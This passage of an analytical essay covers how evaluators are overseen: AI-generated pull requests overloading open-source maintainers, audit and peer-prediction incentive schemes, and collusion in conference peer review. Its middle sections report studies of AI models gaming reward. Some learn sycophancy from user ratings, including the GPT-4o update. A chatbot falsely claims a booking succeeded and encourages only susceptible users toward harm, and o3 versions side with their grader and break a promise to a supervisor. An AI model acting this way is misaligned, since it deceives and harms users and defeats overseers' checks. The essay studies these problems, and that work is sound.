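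Maintainers elsewhere are under similar pressure. In a Linux Foundation survey of 234 open-source contributors and maintainers, the estimates implied that about a quarter of incoming pull requests were low quality or AI-generated (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to a third, and maintainers worried more about burnout than about code quality. The software company Red Hat funded the research (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). The figures are based on respondents' impressions rather than counts, and they may include good AI-written code.

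Large projects also had the most complaints about slow reviews, even though they had more people. Having many contributors evidently doesn't help much if only a few know the code well enough to review it.

### Judging the sender instead of the code

Besides people who use the software, Lamb now gives priority to people who have contributed before, changes that other contributors have approved, and GitHub accounts more than a year old with a reasonable history. Looking at an account takes seconds, while reading a change can take an hour. But newcomers then need a record to get a review, and they can't build one until someone reviews their changes. Lamb acknowledges this but trusts that motivated people will find a way.

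Maintainers often judge quickly that a pull request is low-quality AI work. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (November 2026) covers 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had flagged this way, from 76 of 10,000 popular projects. The monthly number of flagged pull requests rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786, and closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours.

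For comparison, a study from before AI coding tools found that projects merged about 85% of pull requests. The gap is less informative than it looks because the newer study includes only changes that maintainers had already labelled as slop. The flagged changes were no larger than usual, with a median of one commit and two files in both studies, so a maintainer can't identify bad submissions by size alone.

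In 117 cases, the only reason maintainers gave was that the change looked AI-generated, and in 82 they cited the sender's profile. The researchers' table shows that 439 of the flagged changes, about a quarter, received no explanation, although their text says that most received none. Two projects account for 339 of the 439. Only 4.1% of senders protested, which may mean that the labels were usually right, or that newcomers whose work nobody has read go elsewhere.

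*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compares 2025 data from 294 widely used projects with a forecast based on earlier years. The merge rate for pull requests from one-time contributors was 18% below the forecast. Their contributions may have become worse, or maintainers may have become less patient with strangers, but we can't tell which from the merge rate.

Projects that turn newcomers away lose some future maintainers. If one newcomer in 50 eventually reviews 500 changes, the project gets an average of ten future reviews per newcomer, so an hour spent helping one is worthwhile. If automated submissions reduce the proportion to one in 1,000, the average falls to half a review. Lamb's new priorities make sense under those conditions, but they are hard on the few newcomers who would have stayed.

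Miguel de Icaza, who maintains the terminal emulator library SwiftTerm, takes a more welcoming view. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He treats each one as evidence that a user ran into a real problem, and has AI tools review the code before he reads it himself.

He has also faced such rules as a contributor. He offered the game engine Godot a fix that his team had already tested in production and disclosed that he had used AI, and Godot rejected it under its rules. He argues that such rules penalise honesty, since someone who hadn't disclosed their AI use might have got the same fix accepted. In the flagged pull request study, only 14% of senders had disclosed AI use from the start, and maintainers who judge people by what they disclose will soon see less disclosure.

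De Icaza accepts that a project as large as Godot has to protect its volunteers. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve a few hours a month to review randomly chosen submissions from unknown senders. Newcomers would have a small chance of a proper review, and the volunteers could find out how much good work their usual filter rejects.

### Making carelessness costly

An insider who agrees to check something may still approve it without reading it. Lamb reports that maintainers increasingly seem to approve changes just because a coding agent did. If the work is sound, a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. An overseer can tell the two apart by mixing in items with planted faults.

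Let a be the share of items that are planted, d the chance that carelessness on a planted item is exposed, L what the reviewer then loses, and c the cost of the effort needed to check one item. Skipping the check saves c and risks an average loss of a × d × L, so checking pays when

a × d × L ≥ c.

Suppose 5% of items are planted, a careful check takes $20 worth of effort, and a reviewer who approves everything is certain to be caught on each planted item (d = 1). Then L must be at least $400. If the chance of being caught on each planted item is only 50% (d = 0.5), L must be at least $800.

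Careful reviewers miss faults too. If a careful reviewer misses 30% of the planted faults and loses the same amount, L, for each one, checking reduces the risk by only 70%, and L has to rise to about $570. The careful reviewer would then lose around $8.60 per item through honest mistakes. Unless the overseer pays at least that much extra, good reviewers have a reason to leave. Acting only on a pattern of misses would be fairer, but it requires more planted items.

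The larger problem is that most insiders have far less than $400 to lose. An overseer can't fine a volunteer, only stop asking for their help. A paid reviewer does care about losing future work, but if each job pays $5 more than their time is worth, they would have to expect 80 more jobs for dismissal to cost them $400. Insiders are most useful when there are only a few judgments to make, which is also when the threat of dismissal is weakest.

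Planting more items reduces the loss required. If 20% of items are planted, $100 is enough, but the insider then spends a fifth of their scarce time on fake work. In a live project, somebody must make sure a planted fault never reaches users. Volunteers should know about the tests in advance, because people who feel tricked may stop helping.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Rechecking some of the reviewer's real work avoids the need for fake items. The best evidence that this can work comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement on 473 plants.

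The old system had largely failed. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, less than the measurements cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing their figures. For particulate pollution from boilers, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors reported readings just below the limit for 73% of plants, where a false reading was less likely to attract attention than one far below it.

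For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned an auditor at random and paid a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

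Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new arrangement cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Plants also reduced their emissions, presumably because they expected more truthful reports. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported higher pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

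Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes as a package, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, re-checks and bonuses. The bonus alone would probably not have been enough, because doing the measurements properly cost about $520 more per audit than not doing them, while the highest and lowest fees differed by only $350. Auditors may also have feared losing their licence or their place in the programme, which would have increased L. Non-experimental evidence suggests that the bonus helped as well.

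The lesson about who chooses and pays reviewers is easy to apply to AI. A company that sells a coding agent shouldn't pick the people who certify the agent's work, or pay them directly. An independent body could collect fees from several companies and assign the reviewers. Random assignment is much harder, because it needs a pool of people who can do the job, and a small project may have only one maintainer who knows the relevant code.

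Re-checks are also less conclusive for judgments than for pollution readings, which should be similar when competent laboratories test the same chimney. Two honest maintainers can disagree about whether code is fit to merge, so a single disagreement would be weak evidence of carelessness. An overseer could limit the re-checks to factual questions, such as whether the reviewer ran the program or noticed that a function had disappeared.

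### Paying for agreement beyond chance

When an overseer can neither plant a fault nor find out the right answer, they can use peer prediction, a family of payment schemes in which a person's reward depends on how their answers compare with other people's. If a scheme paid for agreement alone, two reviewers could earn the reward by approving everything. *Sequential Peer Prediction* (2016) describes a scheme, proposed by Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, that corrects for this by rewarding agreement on a shared task and subtracting agreement on unrelated ones.

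Suppose half of a set of changes are good and two reviewers independently judge each change correctly 80% of the time. They are both right on 64% of changes and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. Their verdicts on unrelated changes match 50% of the time by chance. Each reviewer earns the difference, 0.18, times the rate the overseer sets. Two reviewers who approve everything agree 100% of the time on both shared and unrelated changes, so they earn nothing. A reviewer who approves everything while the other checks honestly also earns nothing.

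If a share p of changes are good and both reviewers are right with probability q, the average reward is

2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)²

times the rate. To cover $20 of effort in the example, the rate has to be about $111. If 95% of the changes are good, the reward falls to 0.034 and the required rate rises to about $585. The scheme therefore works worst when faults are rare, and that is when a reviewer is most tempted to stop looking for them.

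*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Parkes, 2016) describes a version for questions with more than two answers. In equilibrium, no set of strategies pays more than honest reporting, and honest reporting pays strictly more than answering without looking. One condition for such results, according to *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025), is that reviewers judge several similar, independent tasks. A project that needs one opinion on one unusual change can't meet this condition. The 2025 paper also describes payments designed for people who dislike risk.

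AI tools create a way to cheat that the guarantee doesn't cover. If both reviewers paste the change into the same AI model and copy its verdict, they always agree. Where the model approves half of the changes, each reviewer earns 0.5, nearly three times the reward for honest work, whether or not the model is right. The reviewers don't have to know each other to do this, though reviewers who do can also defeat the scheme by coordinating. The problem is realistic because three-quarters of the maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey already use AI tools to help vet submissions.

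Paying reviewers for agreement can also penalize insiders for using the knowledge that makes them worth asking. Suppose one reviewer remembers that a design failed two years ago, while the other joined last month and sees nothing wrong. The first reviewer loses money by objecting. An overseer should use these schemes only for large batches of routine judgments by people who know roughly the same things, and should give a lone objector the chance to explain.

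### Asking authors to rank their own papers

Another way to save reviewers' time is to use what authors know about their own work. Authors have a reason to exaggerate how good a paper is, but someone with several papers may be more honest about which is best. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has tested the Isotonic Mechanism, a scheme based on this idea.

The author ranks the papers, and the mechanism changes the reviewers' scores as little as possible to fit that order, measured by the sum of squared differences between the old and new scores. Suppose four papers receive 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author considers the third better than the second. The mechanism replaces the 7 and the 4 with their average, so the scores become 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3.

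In *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 1,342 authors ranked their own papers, covering 2,592 submissions. The researchers picked one reviewer's score at random for each paper, adjusted it using the authors' rankings, and compared the result with the average of the other reviewers' scores. The adjustment reduced the squared error by 19% to 23%, depending on how the researchers combined co-authors' rankings.

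The rankings contained some information. Authors' top-ranked papers scored 4.80 on average and their bottom-ranked papers 4.50, although for 42% of authors the bottom-ranked paper scored at least as high as the top-ranked one. But averaging can reduce error without any information from the author. If two papers are equally good and reviewers' mistakes are independent, averaging the two scores halves the squared error, whichever paper the author prefers. Repeating the calculation with random rankings would show how much of the gain came from the authors' knowledge.

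Citations provide a separate test of how authors rank their own papers. Su and Su report in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that authors' top-ranked papers received, on average, twice as many citations over 16 months as their bottom-ranked ones. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, authors had ranked 17 first. But authors may promote their favourites more, which would raise citations even if those papers are no better.

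In 2023, authors knew that their rankings wouldn't affect any decisions, and only 59% said they would probably give the same ranking if it could affect them. Su and colleagues note that a professor might favour a student who is looking for a job. The mathematical guarantee of honesty also assumes that each extra point is worth at least as much to an author as the one before, and *Recommending Best Paper Awards for ML/AI Conferences via the Isotonic Mechanism* (2026) acknowledges that this assumption is hard to justify for real authors.

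The mechanism fails if an author only wants to get papers accepted. Suppose the conference accepts papers that score at least 6, and an author's two papers receive 8 and 5. With an honest ranking, only the better one gets in. If the author claims the weaker paper is better, the mechanism gives both 6.5 and both get in.

ICML's 2026 policy avoids most of this problem by using the rankings only to find doubtful reviews. If the adjusted score differs greatly from the original, the senior researchers in charge of the paper learn that the scores differ, but not which is higher. They can then look at the reviews again or recruit another reviewer. An author can still attract extra attention by lying, but can't raise a score directly.

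A similar scheme could work for someone who submits several AI-written changes to a software project. The submitter can rank the changes in a few minutes, which would help maintainers decide where to look first. This works only if the submitter has read the changes, and Lamb suspects many contributors haven't.

### Pay, recognition, reciprocity and need

Pay is the easiest motive to adjust. It can reward quality as well as time, as the peer-rated bonus in METR's study did. But many open-source projects lack reliable funding for upkeep, according to *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026). Badly designed payments can also add to the work. The software project curl used to pay for valid reports of security flaws, but it ended the programme in January 2026 after the share of valid reports had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30, as Afroz and colleagues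 describe. People had an incentive to send many guesses because the programme paid for correct reports without charging for wrong ones.

Recognition is an inexpensive way to encourage careful checking, but someone has to judge who deserves it. Samsung's research institute in Bangladesh gave a Best Reviewer Award every two months, for which a team read all the review comments from that period. Hasan, Iqbal and colleagues (2021) found in *Using a Balanced Scorecard to Identify Opportunities to Improve Code Review Effectiveness* that the team rarely had time to look at the code involved, and without that context its judgments were often inaccurate.

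The institute later had software estimate which comments were useful. It ranked reviewers by how many comments they made and what share were useful, which favours people who make many small, obviously correct remarks. Someone who studies a change for an hour and correctly approves it without comment gets no credit.

Reciprocity works well when the same people submit and review. In 2026, ICML may reject all the papers of a reviewer who neglects their duties, and it gives the best quarter of reviewers free registration. For a researcher, losing several papers is probably worse than losing $400, and the threat costs the conference little. But the threat deters carelessness only if somebody notices, and a reluctant reviewer can still do the minimum. Open-source projects would find this hard to copy because many of their contributors don't know enough to review other people's code.

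People who need an update for their own work often have reason to check it carefully without an artificial penalty. Suppose a user would lose $2,000 if a faulty update corrupted their data, and a $20 check would catch the fault. Checking is worthwhile for them if at least one update in 100 has such a fault. This gives them no reason to look for faults that affect only other people, so a project could ask the people who need a change to test it on their own work, and pay maintainers to check how it affects everyone else.

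## Training on the approval of users

People who use AI for their own work check much of its output anyway, and nobody has to pay them. They know what their document should say, what their code has to do and why they asked, so they need to learn almost no context before judging a response. Paid annotators follow written guidelines and have to guess what a stranger wanted. AI developers therefore have good reason to collect users' reactions and train models on them.

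A user can rate an answer within seconds. Over the next few hours they may keep it, edit it or throw it away, so even users who never rate answers provide information. Weeks later they may complain that a booking didn't exist or that a program lost their data. Later reactions reflect more of what happened, but they are rarer, and it is harder to tell which answer caused them. The best-documented attempts at training use the earliest reactions.

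### How a reaction becomes a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot can attach a heart to an answer, and do so for about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get one. This kind of predictor, called a reward model, can score new answers during training without waiting for people. The chatbot wrote four answers at a time, and training made it more likely to produce the one with the highest score. Other reward models, trained on annotators' judgments, scored helpfulness and safety.

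In a live test, the version trained hardest on hearts received 28% more of them, about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of answers instead of 0.72%, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When one user greeted a heart-trained version, it wished them a wonderful day, as if they were leaving.

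### Where approval departs from quality

Goodbyes are a harmless example of a general problem. Suppose a model has failed at part of a task. If it admits this, the user approves with probability h. If it hides the failure, the user approves with probability u unless they discover it before rating, which happens with probability d. Assuming that users never approve once they discover a hidden failure, hiding it earns more on average when

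(1 − d)u > h.

If u is 90% and h is 20%, hiding a failure earns more approval unless users discover at least 78% of hidden failures in time. They will usually spot a wrong name in a letter, but not a bug that appears after a month.

Knowing the material doesn't protect users from flattery. Someone who asks for comments on their own novel knows it better than anyone, but may also be the most pleased by praise. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on preferences can penalize accurate answers that contradict what a user believes. Larger models can be more prone to flattery because they are better at inferring people's views.

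Timing also distorts ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, notes that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on those ratings can learn to skip the question and write a long answer immediately. The developers used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank candidate answers for the training data, not as a direct reward, which limited how strongly the model could optimize for them.

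### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The other changes affected the model's use of memory and newer data. This early assessment doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings.

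Before the release, OpenAI employees who knew the company's rules for model behaviour well had spent time talking to the model. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. OpenAI gave their approval more weight than the employees' doubts and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

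The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same signal that the company had just added to training. If people click thumbs-up when a model flatters them, a test that counts thumbs-ups will record flattery as an improvement. The employees instead compared the model with written rules about how it should behave.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It then promised to test for sycophancy before releases, give hands-on testing more weight and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, who may not be typical users.

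### Training on susceptible users

Months before the withdrawal, Williams, Carroll and colleagues had tested how far training on approval could change a model's behavior (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024), using AI models to play the users. In their main experiments, they started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training, and repeatedly trained it on the conversations that the simulated users had rated especially high or low.

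In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that failed, which the user couldn't see. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the user really wanted to go. In another, users told the chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs again. The researchers varied how many of these users were susceptible, meaning that they would approve if the chatbot encouraged them.

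Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It told the two groups apart by clues in users' backgrounds, such as signs of gullibility. It also did this when the clues had nothing to do with gullibility.

Susceptible users can matter even if they are only 2% of all users. Suppose encouragement raises their approval by g and lowers everyone else's by b. A model that encourages everyone gains approval only if 0.02g is greater than 0.98b, so g has to be more than 49 times b. A model that can identify the susceptible users and encourage only them gains 0.02g and loses nothing. An overseer who samples its conversations at random will find that at least 98% look fine.

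Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. When another AI model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harm in the conversations about harmful wishes, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The safety data did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

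The simulated users rewarded harmful answers by design, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. The models were also small and are now old. Meta's trial and the GPT-4o update have since shown that training on real users' approval can make models say what pleases people, but not that it makes them single out vulnerable users. Han and colleagues compared kinds of conversation, not kinds of user, so their trial couldn't have revealed this. The number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, so those would be sensible places to look for it.

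### Pleasing the grader or the user

When the user's rating is the reward, a model that tries to help and one that only tries to earn a good rating may behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to tell the two motives apart. It tests whether training teaches models to follow their grader, the automated process that scores their work.

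The researchers trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. If R is how often a copy uses the style, the model's tendency to follow the grader is

R(grader prefers it, users don't) − R(users prefer it, grader doesn't).

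A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The researchers converted the two rates to log-odds before subtracting, so that they could compare styles that were not equally common at the start.

Researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The models' choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

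In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other said that the grader wanted honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time with the first set and 9% with the second. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Before it saw any documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time, so the change in its behaviour came from learning that the grader valued honesty.

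These were intermediate versions, not the o3 that OpenAI released, and the increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. The grader was also a program rather than a person. Still, if a developer trains on predicted thumbs-ups, the program that predicts them becomes the grader. A capable model could then learn to work out what earns a thumbs-up and do that even when something else would serve the user better.

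### Why a rewarded verdict is a poor audit

An insider's verdict on a model's work is weaker evidence after the model trains on such verdicts. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and a user notices 70 of them. If the developer uses the user's verdicts only to audit the model, it learns about most of the errors. If it trains the model on the verdicts and this removes 90% of the errors the user can notice, 7 of those remain, along with the 30 the user missed. The model now makes 37 errors instead of 100, but the user notices only 19% of them, so their approval is weak evidence that the work is correct. If the model has also learned to hide errors, there may be more than 30 that the user can't see.

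Meta's heart predictor worked well as an audit before anyone trained a chatbot on it. Across ten versions of the chatbot that hadn't been trained directly on hearts, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. Han and colleagues suggest using it, alongside other checks, to stop releases that users would like less. After a chatbot has been trained on the predictor, a higher score could just mean that the chatbot says goodbye more often.

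It therefore helps to have a second measure that can diverge from the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a failed release. Before it, a reward model's preference for the new version over the old one was 70.7% on users' conversations but only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, one measure of engagement barely moved and another fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two scores, or a very high score on either, as a warning. Engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, but the same approach would work with a better one.

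An audit can also turn into a reward by accident. If each bad version has a 10% chance of passing, a developer who keeps submitting them has a 65% chance of getting one through within ten attempts. An overseer should limit the number of attempts, or bring in insiders whose verdicts haven't influenced earlier versions.

### How developers check an agent's code

Programmers have stronger reasons than most users to look closely at AI output, because they have to keep working with the code. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 84% of developers used AI coding tools, but nearly half of those didn't trust the output. Experienced developers tend to read the code, while novices rely more on explanations and on whether the program appears to work. Less experienced developers report the largest productivity gains and the most trouble reviewing what agents write,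 so their approval may be enthusiastic but poorly informed.

Tests don't fully solve this, because the agent often writes them along with the code. If it misunderstood the request, its tests can contain the same misunderstanding. Wang and colleagues point out that users then have to check the tests too.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examined how people check code in practice, using almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work in about half of all turns, while the agent asked for clarification in only about 3%. Developers committed 59.4% of the code that agents wrote, saving it to the project's history.

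The logs suggest a problem with using committed code as a training signal, though it seems better than a thumbs-up because it shows what people were willing to use.

| | Agent wrote nearly all the committed code | Agent and user both wrote code | User wrote all the committed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's code that users committed | 65.0% | 55.9% | – |
| New security vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

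Users accepted the most code in the sessions where an automatic scanner found the most vulnerabilities. Baumann and colleagues note that higher acceptance could mean better code or less scrutiny, and the scanner's results make the second explanation more plausible. The sessions may have involved different kinds of work, and these early adopters may not be typical. But if less scrutiny explains the difference, rewarding a model for accepted code would favour the code it writes for users who don't check it.

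### Whether later outcomes correct early approval

The obvious remedy is to delay the rating until users have seen the outcome. Someone who rates the booking chatbot after the trip will have discovered its lie, so lying won't improve the rating. Researchers can also follow what happens to code after a project merges it.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, tracked 648,959 lines of code from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. Other programmers did not change AI agents' code sooner than they changed human code in the same projects. When every pull request counted equally, the hazard ratio was 0.83, so an untouched line from an agent was about 17% less likely to change at any given time than one from a human. The difference was not significant when every line counted equally.

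Research on bug fixes is less consistent. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) found that 3.68% of agents' pull requests led to a follow-up fix within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of human ones. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' code lasted about as long as human code but needed more corrections. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that caused them and found that agents' changes were no more likely than human ones to cause bugs.

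At a company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), programmers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change than after other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so most of the difference in bug fixes probably reflects how busy they were rather than bad code.

Together, these studies make it unlikely that accepted agent code was failing on a large scale, though much of the evidence concerns agents from 2025. They can't show that each early approval was right. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran an automatic quality checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a merge was not a reliable sign of good code.

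The survival of code isn't a reliable sign of its quality either, because it may survive only because nobody needed to change it. Rahman and colleagues found that a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether it would change than the code in it. A model rewarded for code that survives could do well by putting it in files that people rarely open.

Later outcomes are also weak evidence about a single change. A developer would need about 2,500 pull requests of each kind to reliably detect a difference as small as 3.68% versus 2.34%. Outcomes can therefore help compare two models after months of use, but a maintainer deciding on a change today still needs to read the code.

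Users never discover some failures, however long the overseer waits. If the booking tool fails and the chatbot talks the user out of the trip, the user has no reason to suspect the failure. Users may also never hear about harm to other people.

Training on later outcomes could even encourage manipulation. In another experiment, Williams and colleagues designed simulated users who enjoyed taking a risky action and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the chatbot learned to push them towards such actions. A real model rewarded when users come back could similarly learn to make them dependent on it.

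*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a more flexible method, which predicts several kinds of user behaviour over different periods and lets developers reward some and penalise others. Developers still have to decide what each behaviour means, because a user who returns the next day may have liked the answer or may still have the same problem. An overseer could ask a random sample of users a month later whether the work had held up, and could keep their responses out of training so that they remain useful as an audit.

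## Collusion between evaluators and those they judge

In collusion, evaluators and the people they judge deliberately agree on dishonest judgments because both sides benefit. Users who reward flattery and scientists who favour their own field, by contrast, usually mean no harm.

An overseer who relies on people who already know the material is more exposed to collusion than one who hires strangers. If the overseer picks three checkers at random from 2,000 people, a particular accomplice has a 0.15% chance of being among them. If only six people know the codebase, the chance is 50%. Those six probably know each other, so one can approach another privately. They will also meet again, so they can return a favour later without paying money.

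### What a false report is worth

The economist Jean Tirole set out the standard model of this problem in 1986. A principal can't judge an agent's work and relies on a supervisor to report on it. Here the overseer is the principal, the insider is the supervisor, and the agent is whoever gains from approval, such as a contributor who submits AI-written code or the company that sells the AI system. Let G be the agent's gain from a false report and L what the supervisor loses by making one, including the risk of punishment. A deal is possible whenever

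G > L,

because any payment between L and G leaves both of them better off.

Suppose a contributor gains $5,000 if a faulty change is accepted, and the overseer rechecks 5% of verdicts and always recognises a false one. To deter the maintainer from accepting a bribe of up to $5,000, the penalty for being caught must be at least $100,000. Under similar conditions, a $400 penalty was enough to deter carelessness, because a careless reviewer saves only $20 of effort. Checks that prevent carelessness may therefore do little to prevent collusion.

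In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but can't invent it, so the principal can pay the supervisor for reporting faults, as long as the reward is at least what the agent would pay for silence. This is harder in practice because people do invent faults when paid to report them, as the software project curl found, and because a company may gain far more from a favourable verdict than an overseer can match. An overseer can instead give each verdict less influence, or make it harder for evaluators and authors to find each other. Computer science conferences have tried the second approach on a large scale.

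### How reviewers get each other's papers

ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had 18,054 reviewers in 2026, too many for anyone to assign by hand. Software at such conferences scores each reviewer's expertise on each paper, based largely on how closely the paper resembles the reviewer's own publications. Reviewers also bid by saying which papers they would like to review. The software then picks the set of assignments with the highest total score, while limiting workloads and avoiding conflicts of interest.

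A reviewer's bids can strongly affect which papers they are assigned. In a formula based on one that the conference NeurIPS used in 2016, a positive bid doubles the score for matching a reviewer with a paper. Many reviewers also have their own papers at the same conference, and *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (Kuznetsov, Afzal and colleagues, 2024) points out that this gives them a reason to abuse their role. Members of a collusion ring bid on each other's papers and give high scores to the ones they are assigned.

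Reviewers and authors have colluded repeatedly. *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) quotes a report that committee members and authors at one conference had bid to review each other's papers and pushed for them, breaking the conference's conflict-of-interest rules. Investigations at several AI conferences in 2024 and 2025 found 94 reviewer profiles that involved fake identities. In August 2026, AAAI, which runs another large AI conference, told its community that it had evidence of people arranging bids outside the reviewing platform so that they could review each other's papers (AAAI, 2026).

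AAAI responded by barring people who bid on each other's papers from reviewing each other. The software now avoids other mutual reviews where it can, and organisers will audit any that remain. Offenders face penalties ranging from rejection of their papers to bans of several years.

A large conference can prevent people from reviewing each other's papers with very little loss of expertise. When AAAI did so in 2021, the total expertise score fell by only 0.01%, according to *Tradeoffs in Preventing Manipulation in Paper Bidding for Reviewer Assignment* (2022). *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (2022), the organisers' account, describes further rules against giving a paper to two reviewers who were close in the network of co-authors or came from the same region.

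But a ring of three can get round a ban on two-way reviewing if each member reviews the next one's paper. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (Boehmer, 2021) reports that assignments without short cycles always exist in some realistic settings, so organisers can often exclude small rings too. They can't prevent a reviewer from returning the favour at another conference. A software project with only two maintainers can't even ban two-way reviewing, because each has to review the other's changes.

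### The identity leak of November 2025

Conferences also make collusion harder by hiding authors' and reviewers' names from each other. On 27 November 2025, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview, its reviewing platform, that exposed these names. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but by then somebody had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and the data was circulating online.

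In its *Response to Security Incident*, ICLR says it heard almost immediately of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Outsiders also harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. One person posted public comments on 600 papers identifying the reviewers. People reportedly might have known about the bug since 11 November, so ICLR couldn't tell which changes to reviews in those weeks were honest.

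ICLR froze the discussions, restored every review to its state before the discussion period, and gave each paper a new area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision. Restoring the reviews also erased changes by reviewers who had honestly been persuaded by an author's reply, though the new area chairs could still read the discussions. ICLR banned community members who had colluded or harassed people, and rejected their papers.

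The leak did much less harm where reviewing was nearly over. ACL Rolling Review's *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) describes the effect on its own reviews as very minor, because nearly all were already final. An overseer who can't keep evaluators' names secret permanently can still try to keep them secret until the verdicts are in.

In a later ICLR retrospective, the organisers reported that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions much as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that their response had worked. This is weak evidence, because collusion can change which borderline papers get in without changing the overall pattern.

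Reviewers in open-source projects aren't anonymous, so anyone who wants to bribe or threaten a maintainer can look up who approves changes to a file.

### Searching the bids for rings

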